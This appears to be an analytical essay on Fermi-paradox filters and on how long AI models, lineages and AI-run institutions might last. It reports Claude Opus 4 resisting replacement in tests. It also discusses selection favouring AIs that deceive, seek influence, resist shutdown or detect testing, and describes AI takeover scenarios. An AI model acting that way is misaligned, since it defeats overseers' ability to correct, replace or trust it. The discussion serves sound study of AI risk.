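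Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object to applying a rule about cities to a civilisation. Unlike a single city, national governments and international bodies can learn from one city's mistakes and regulate all cities. The rule isn't universal even among cities, since crime in India rises more slowly than population, with an exponent of 0.87. They add that Babylon and Angkor, which Wong and Bartlett cite as collapses, failed locally and passed their resources and culture to their successors.

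Jackson and Criado-Perez's best argument is that burnout and awakening, like any filter, can explain the empty sky only if they stop almost every civilisation from continuing to grow. They claim only that continued growth has a chance large enough to matter, not that it is likely. If most civilisations choose stability, the model predicts that they are long-lived and hard to see, not that they die.

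### Falling birth rates

A population can also disappear because people have too few children. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) projects what would happen if the recent decline in fertility continued until the world average settled at 1.35 births per woman, then stayed there for centuries. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, so each generation would be 64 percent as large as the one before. With about 29 years per generation, the population would fall tenfold every 150 years.

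| World population | Year reached with 1.35 births per woman | Year reached with 0.6 births per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2549 | 2273 |
| 1 million | 2700 | 2327 |
| 100,000 | 2851 | 2381 |
| 10,000 | 3002 | 2434 |

Dougan treats 10,000 people as the threshold of extinction. He thinks other intelligent species would follow the same path, because they would have few predators, keep most of their infants alive, control their own reproduction, and become comfortable enough to find other things to do.

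The arithmetic is correct, but it applies one average fertility rate to everyone for almost a thousand years. Suppose 1 percent of a peak population of 10 billion belongs to communities that keep having 2.5 children per woman and pass on this preference. After 15 generations, or about 435 years, these communities have grown to 1.4 billion people, while everyone else has declined to 13 million. Some children leave such communities, which slows their growth. But extinction would require low fertility to persist in every group, and selection works against that because people who want more children leave more descendants to inherit the preference.

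Several European countries had fertility below replacement in the 1930s and then had a baby boom, which counts against Dougan's further claim that no advanced economy has reversed a decline in fertility. More recent declines have lasted longer, so a large fall in population is quite possible. Extinction would require much more, and low fertility would be a filter only if it caused extinction on almost every inhabited planet.

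He recognises the possibility that machines could carry on after people had gone, but argues that they are only tools and would stop working. He takes the empty sky as a sign that machines never become conscious. This doesn't follow, because an automated factory doesn't need to be conscious to repair and copy itself.

### AI before settlement

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, attributes the end of civilisations to AI. He argues that AI improves quickly because it is mainly a matter of computation, while settling other planets is slow because it is limited by energy, materials and the human body. Every civilisation would therefore develop superintelligent AI while it still lived on one planet. Automated weapons might then escalate a war that destroyed it, or the AI might find its makers a nuisance and kill them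 with a virus.

If almost every civilisation ends this way, Garrett expects L, the time for which it stays detectable, to be about 100 to 200 years. He multiplies the astronomical factors in the Drake equation to get 0.1, and assumes another 0.1 for the chances of life, intelligence and technology together. This gives

N = 0.01 × L

or one to two civilisations in the Galaxy at a time, which fits the failure to find any.

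But Garrett chose L based on his view of how soon AI disasters would come, so the silence doesn't confirm it. He notes that biologists often propose much lower chances for life and intelligence. If those chances were a thousand times lower, an L of 100,000 to 200,000 years would fit the silence equally well.

A more serious problem is that an AI capable of destroying its makers might outlive them and become a lasting, perhaps visible, intelligence itself. Garrett accepts that machines would be especially suited to space travel, and that many people expect the first aliens we meet to be machines. He takes their absence to mean that the machines perish too. That makes the filter harder to believe, because it now has to eliminate both almost every civilisation and the AI that destroyed it. If AI destroyed its makers 99 percent of the time, but one in ten of those AIs survived and spread, the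 Galaxy would have more visible machine civilisations than biological ones.

A global nuclear war could destroy the makers and their machines together, which avoids this objection. But the war would have to happen almost everywhere and leave nobody able to rebuild.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates how much energy machines would need to spread. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar panels near the Earth's orbit could supply within a day. The paper concludes that any filter probably acts before a civilisation has automated industry in space. This is a good reply to Garrett, but if the machines spread as quietly as the paper predicts, their apparent absence is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

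### When danger falls with time

All the causes above would be less threatening if a civilisation could make itself safer as it aged. The most familiar proposal is to settle other worlds. Garrett thinks separate settlements could test dangerous AI in isolation and learn from each other's disasters. Sotos would treat each planet as a civilisation with its own *E* and *P*.

Extra worlds help surprisingly little if nobody replaces the ones that fail. With a constant and independent hazard on each, ten worlds last only about 2.9 times as long as one before the last dies. It is much better if worlds found new ones faster than they fail. If each world founds others at a rate *b* and dies at a lower rate *d*, the chance that a civilisation with *n* worlds ever dies out is

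(*d*/*b*)ⁿ

When *b* is twice *d*, the chance is 50 percent for one world and about 0.1 percent for ten. The worlds lose this protection if a war, a computer virus or a hostile AI can spread between them, as it can between connected societies on Earth.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) argues that exponential growth always ends, because resource use can't keep growing faster than supply. At 2 percent a year, consumption would rise 100-billion-fold in about 1,300 years, far too little time for ships to reach most of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars. A civilisation must therefore slow its growth or collapse. Those that slow their growth could last a very long time, and we might not have noticed them.

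This is a convincing argument against endless rapid growth, but slow growth could still have filled the Galaxy. A civilisation that spread at a thousandth of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in 100 million years, about 1 percent of the Galaxy's age. Haqq-Misra and Baum can be right only if almost every long-lived civilisation expands far more slowly than that or stops.

A broader claim is that most of the danger falls within a short period. Carl Sagan called it a "time of perils", when a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. Toby Ord defends a version of the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). A civilisation that survives the period faces a lower hazard and may last for millions of years.

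The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this claim in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). He points out that people who believe current risk is very high can expect a long future only if the claim is true. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four when *r* is 20 percent. Removing all the risk from the present century would add one century to that number, whatever the value of *r*, because the risk returns in the next.

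A long future therefore requires the risk to fall soon and by a great deal. The table shows the expected number of further centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 5% per century | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 14 | 65 | 6,400 |
| 10 centuries | 6 | 14 | 1,080 |
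| 50 centuries | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk too weak. One is that richer societies will spend more on safety. He replies that the most feared dangers, such as engineered diseases and AI, come more from new technology than from consumption, so growth may keep adding to them. Another is that people will become wiser, but there is little evidence that wisdom grows fast enough to cut the risk a thousandfold. A third is that people will settle other planets, but this may come too late, and it offers little protection from dangers that can follow the settlers.

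Given these objections, optimists need a specific mechanism that lowers the risk and keeps it low, although the objections don't show that the risk will stay high. The objections matter less to someone who thinks the risk is already low, because at a constant 0.1 percent per century a civilisation could expect to last another 999 centuries.

A short time of perils would also be too weak to be the Great Filter. If the risk of collapse were 20 percent per century, about a third of civilisations would survive five centuries. For only one in a million to survive, the risk would have to stay at that level for about 6,200 years. Anyone who expects the perils to be short and survivable therefore needs another explanation for why we detect no other civilisations. The simplest is that very few ever begin.

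## Which of these base rates apply to artificial minds

A machine that destroyed its makers might outlast them, and Garrett's model of AI as the Great Filter does not easily rule this out. Whether humans survive advanced AI is therefore a separate question from whether AI systems last, and the same measure can affect the two in opposite ways. A reliable off switch, for instance, should improve humans' chances of survival but shorten the lives of AI systems.

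"AI systems" covers several things that can end separately. A running copy is one instance of a program on a computer, and it may last only long enough to answer a question. The weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, are stored in a file that can sit unused for years and then run again unchanged. A model family, such as Claude or GPT, continues as long as its developer keeps producing successors. A set of goals can outlast all of these if developers train later systems to pursue it. It can also disappear while the weights survive, because new instructions or a little extra training can give the same model different goals.

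### How AI models have ended so far

So far, AI models have ended because their owners decided to withdraw them. The table uses Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the shutdown schedule OpenAI publishes for developers. It counts each model's lifespan from the date in its technical name, which is usually close to its release.

| Model | Date in its name | Withdrawal | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
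| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 29 months |

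Anthropic has retired eleven models with dated names, a median of 14 months after the date in the name. It retired none of them within a year of that date and all but one within two years. A constant hazard with the same mean would have ended about half of them in the first year, so the exponential formula fits AI models much worse than it fits empires. These are planned replacements, and the main reason is cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI's email to developers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, gives reliability and a simpler choice of models as the reasons for a round of shutdowns in 2026.

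Withdrawal also does not always end a model's use or its lineage. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI sometimes sells private access to a model after its public shutdown. Every model on the two companies' lists has a recommended replacement, usually from the same family. Counting these withdrawals as extinctions would repeat the mistake of counting a fossil hamster species as extinct when it had evolved into the next named species. However, a new model may not inherit its predecessor's weights, and more often inherits data, code and the developer's methods.

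In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of any it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way to object. Anthropic also cited the wishes of users attached to a particular model, the needs of researchers, and the possibility that models have interests of their own, which it calls the most speculative reason. The company also interviews models before it retires them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. Claude Opus 3 was the first to complete the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

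The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitment went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. But the survival of the files still depends on the survival of one firm. Open-weight models are probably safer in this respect, because anyone can download a copy and the developer can't recall it.

### Agents left to run

A stored file can survive without doing anything, but an AI system that had to keep itself going would need to act sensibly for a long time. Since 2025, researchers have tested this ability with simulated businesses.

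Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it assumed that deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, concluded that the business had failed, tried to close it, and then tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. Every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear link to when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, became full, so a shortage of memory probably wasn't the cause.

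The test's successor runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. In a version where three models competed on the same street, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because rivals take each other's customers. Andon Labs, the company behind these tests, also had AI agents running seven real machines by August 2025, with total sales of just over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

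*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a larger task, in which one agent managed 20 machines with a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Five models each completed three runs, and all fifteen runs ended with more money than they started with. That is a real change from 2025, although the tests differ too much to measure the improvement. But only GPT-6.1 Sol, which averaged 309,000 yuan, beat a simple set of stock-control rules, which made 211,000.

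Daily growth in assets was also lower late in the simulation than early on in 13 of the 15 runs. In one of them, an agent made four requests to send out stock it didn't have, corrected itself, and made the same requests five days later. Shi and colleagues warn that conditions changed during the simulation, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents got worse.

All of this concerns running copies, over shorter periods than it seems. A run of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours of real time. Nobody has a record of an AI agent operating for years without human help.

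### Models that learn from models

A model family could also decay from one generation to the next if developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this decay in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) after training each generation of a small language model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

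Rare things disappear first, much as rare gene variants do in a small population. If a phrase appears in one sentence in 1,000 and the next model learns from 1,000 sentences, the phrase has a 37 percent chance of being missing from all of them. Later generations then have nowhere to learn it from.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the result depends on throwing away the old data. In a simple statistical model, if each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original error. If developers keep all earlier data and add to it, the *k*th batch makes up only 1/*k* of the pile and contributes 1/*k*² as much error. The total is then

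1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is 10 times the original in one case and 1.55 times in the other.

The dispute continued later in 2024, when *Strong Model Collapse*, by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, found that as little as 1 percent of artificial data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight different definitions of "model collapse" in the research and argued that the catastrophic predictions depend on conditions no sensible developer would allow. On the evidence so far, artificial data may slow a model family's progress, but developers who keep the original human text seem able to avoid steady decay. They can also go back to older weights, which no animal lineage can do.

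### Which causes of extinction carry over

The causes that matter for animals and states apply very unevenly to software:

| Cause | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reproduction | Mostly not | Copying a file is quick, but building chips and data centres is not |
| Energy cost of intelligence | Yes, as money | Owners stop running a model when a cheaper one does the job |
| Small numbers | Partly | Models need no mates, but a few owners or sites may hold every copy |
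| Lost knowledge | Partly | Copies can be exact, but a file is useless without machines and people able to run it |
| Competitors | Yes | New models replace old ones within a year or two |
| Dependence on a complex economy | Yes, more than for humans | Every running copy needs electricity, chips and repairs |

The speed of recovery depends on hardware. If factories could double the world's supply of AI chips every year, replacing a loss of 90 percent would take a little over three years, which is faster than most mammal populations could recover. If the factories were also lost, it could take decades.

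A bigger brain in guppies has to bring benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and a more capable AI model similarly has to earn more than it costs to run. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol cost roughly $240 per run, compared with $3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it earned about 175,000 yuan more, which is around a hundred times the extra cost. The cheaper model would be the better choice for a task with too little money at stake to cover that extra cost.

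Exact copying removes the mechanism that Henrich proposed for Tasmania. The copying loss in his model, α, can be zero for a digital file, and the smallest population that can preserve the skill then falls below one. The skills needed to make advanced chips could still be lost this way, because for now people hold many of them and pass them on imperfectly.

Dependence on the economy is the most important row for the near future. No AI system could run for a day without electricity, which humans lived without for hundreds of thousands of years. Until machines can maintain their own power stations and chip factories, the hazard for running AI systems must be at least as high as for industrial civilisation. Industrial civilisation has lasted only about 200 years, which is too short to rule out a risk as high as 1 in 87 per year.

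### Copying and shared failure

If machines did reach that point, some researchers think they could last a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI (AI that can do nearly any work a person can) could pursue the same aims for millions and perhaps trillions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

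Human institutions drift because their members die and successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. An AI institution could store its goals digitally, along with complete copies of the minds that first understood them. If later systems disagreed about what a goal meant, they could restart one of those minds and ask it.

Error correction keeps a model's files intact. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping between checks. A single copy would pick up about 16 million errors. With three copies and a majority vote on every bit, an error survives only if at least two copies flip the same bit. The chance of that is about 3 in a trillion per bit, so about 48 errors would remain. With five copies, the chance of even one error in the whole file is about 1 in 6,000.

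This argument is weak because it assumes that the copies fail independently. A single shock can destroy them all, as it can destroy knowledge held by closely linked societies. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies, each with a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces lost copies each year from the survivors. If the copies fail independently, it takes 10 billion years on average to lose them all. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy cuts the average to about 100 years.

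| Number of copies | Yearly risk of losing all, independent failures only | Yearly risk with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% |

After the third copy, more copies hardly help. To last a million years on average, the institution would have to reduce the common risk to one in a million per year, which it can't do by adding storage.

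A single cause can already end many AI systems at once. OpenAI shuts down customers' specially trained versions of a model on the same day as the model they are based on. Identical copies also share every flaw, so one computer virus or one mistaken conclusion could affect them all. Making the copies different would protect them, as genetic variation protects a species from disease, but they might then interpret their goals differently, which exact copying was meant to prevent. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid part of the problem by assuming an institution powerful enough to defeat its enemies, though this offers less protection against flaws in the institution itself.

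### Displacement by a more capable species

People often discuss human survival by analogy with our extinct relatives. Richard Ngo set out what he called the second species argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). According to this argument, people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and these AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own that conflict with what humans want. The AIs will therefore end up in control of humanity's future, in the same way that humans control the fate of gorillas, mostly without hating them.

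The Neanderthals are the usual example of one intelligent lineage being wiped out by another, although researchers haven't established that *H. sapiens* caused their extinction. Even if it did, the comparison with AI is imperfect, because developers have kinds of control over AI systems that Neanderthals never had over *H. sapiens*. Developers choose what their systems learn from, discard versions that behave badly, and control the electricity the systems run on.

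AI systems and humans also need partly different resources. In the competition model for Neanderthals, a rival that takes a share *a* of the resources leaves enough for a population of (1 − *a*)*K*, where *K* is the number the land could otherwise support. A rival that takes half the resources therefore halves the population, and only one that takes everything causes extinction. AI systems would compete with people for land and energy, but they might take much less than all of it, or get most of what they need elsewhere. An AI could also kill people deliberately, which this model leaves out.

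Design and ownership are good reasons to expect a different outcome only if designers get the behaviour they intend and owners keep control. Anthropic didn't intend Claude Opus 4 to resist replacement, but it did so in tests. Owners also have less control once switching a system off would do them too much harm, as might happen if AI ran the power grid or the army. The analogy is best taken as a warning about what a large gap in ability makes possible. It can't provide a probability, because the outcome would depend on the features that distinguish AI from a rival species.

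### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will come to shape AIs more than their designers do. Evolution can happen without genes if there is variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well variants spread. AI models vary, developers build new ones from what worked in the old, and the more useful ones get copied more. Hendrycks expects companies and armies that hand decisions to AI to outcompete those that hesitate. Over many rounds, he expects this to favour systems that gain influence, deceive when it helps them and are hard to switch off. He doubts that the forces that produced cooperation among animals would protect us, because AIs might gain more from cooperating with each other than with humans.

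In *The selfish machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they think it is closer to domestication. Cattle breeders chose calm animals, and developers can likewise choose obedient models, even in a ruthless market, because customers don't want a product that works against them. They do agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection would favour whatever spread best.

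This distinction matters because it affects how fast a trait can spread. Suppose that a trait helps a model leave 10 percent more successors than its rivals in each generation, and that 1 percent of models start with it. After about 48 generations, half of all models would have the trait. If a generation lasts 14 months, like a typical Claude model, that would take 56 years, which gives developers plenty of time to notice. If programs copied themselves every week, the trait would spread that far in less than a year.

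Hendrycks's best reply to the domestication argument is that developers can select only for what they can observe. Choosing the models that seem safest in tests could favour models that are safe, or models that recognise when they are being tested. Customers also don't always want what is good for them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a campaign by users to save a model they had grown attached to. A critic argued that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If so, its ability to please helped it survive against its developer's wishes, without the model planning anything. OpenAI's schedule does keep two versions of GPT-4o available to developers until about a month after GPT-5 is retired, but price or customers' old software could explain that just as well.

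AI systems do undergo selection, and for now humans do most of the selecting. We can learn more from this about which traits will last than about how long any system will. A lineage of AIs under strong selection might persist for a very long time while its goals changed completely, which is the opposite of what Finnveden and his co-authors describe.

### Old civilisations and artificial minds

If artificial minds outlast biological ones, most old civilisations elsewhere should be artificial. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick argued this in papers on the "postbiological universe" in 2003 and 2008. He thinks the improvement of intelligence drives cultural evolution, so any society that can improve its intelligence artificially eventually will. Human technology went from the first radios to AI in little more than a century. If a civilisation has radio for 1,000 years before machines take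 over, and the machines last a million years, an observer who encounters it at a random time has a 99.9 percent chance of finding machines.

Dick's argument assumes that the machines last, so it can't be evidence that artificial minds persist. If the machines typically failed after a few centuries, most civilisations with radio would still be biological.

A dispute in 2026 concerned whether such machines would expand into space. The astrophysicist Sergei Popov proposed that civilisations hand over their largest decisions to AI as they become too complex for anyone else to manage. He argued that much of the appeal of conquering a galaxy lies in prestige and romance, so a rational AI might see no reason to do it. Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, replies in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that the same AI would still want backups. A single catastrophe could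 destroy a civilisation confined to one place, and small probes carrying archives and repair equipment would reduce that risk using few resources.

He puts this as a condition. If *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation with no backups, *V* is the value it places on surviving, and *c* is the cost of the probes, then sending them is rational when

*pV* > *c*

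This leaves out that backups remove only a share *q* of the risk and bring an expected loss *d* of their own, because a distant branch might turn against its makers or replicate out of control. The condition should be *pqV* > *c* + *d*, which fails when *d* is large enough, however little the probes cost. Ivliev discusses the danger and expects a careful AI to limit replication and check on its probes. But a reply from a probe 100 light-years away would arrive 200 years after the question was sent.

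His stronger argument is that Popov's proposal explains the lack of visible civilisations only if nearly all of them decide the same way. A single one that valued backups could colonise a large region over a few million years. The proposal is therefore a poor explanation of why we see no others, though it is a plausible account of what one AI might choose. The choice also affects how long a civilisation is likely to last. Staying at home leaves all its copies exposed to the same disasters, whereas colonies around different stars are about the most independent copies anyone could make.

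### Choosing a reference class

With so short a record of their own, artificial minds have to borrow a base rate from something else, and the answer depends almost entirely on the choice:

| Reference class | What it might apply to | Typical lifetime | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models with dated names | A model's time in public service | 14 months (median) | The weights and the family continue |
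| Empires | An institution run by AI | 220–300 years (mean) | AI staff needn't age or be replaced |
| Human species | A lineage of AI systems | About 700,000 years (mean) | AI depends on industry and can copy itself exactly |
| Mammal species | A lineage of AI systems | 560,000 to 4 million years (mean) | As above |
| Files with a 1% yearly common risk | Stored weights | 100 years (mean) | The 1 percent is invented |

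Gott's rule doesn't require us to choose a class of similar things, but we still have to choose a starting date. Chatbots like ChatGPT have been in wide use for about four years, which gives a 95 percent range of five weeks to 156 years for their future. AI research as a field dates from 1956, which gives a range of about two to 2,700 years.

We can narrow down the relevant base rates by asking what would end the thing in question. Stored weights last as long as someone maintains the archive, so the survival of companies and libraries is more relevant than that of mammals. A running copy depends on its owner's budget. The goals of a powerful AI have no good reference class, because nothing in the past could copy its intentions exactly.

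Choosing a base rate for human survival is harder still, because the two most natural reference classes suggest opposite answers. AI resembles other human species in its abilities, and all of those species died out after *H. sapiens* spread across their range. But AI is also a technology, and no technology has ended humanity. If we count 1,000 important inventions, the rule used earlier for stars puts the chance per invention below about 3 in 1,000.

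Someone could combine the two base rates. Suppose the fate of our relatives implies a 90 percent chance of extinction and the record of inventions implies 0.3 percent. Giving the relatives a tenth of the weight makes the combined chance about 9 percent, and giving them half makes it about 45 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the weight, which we can't determine from either record.
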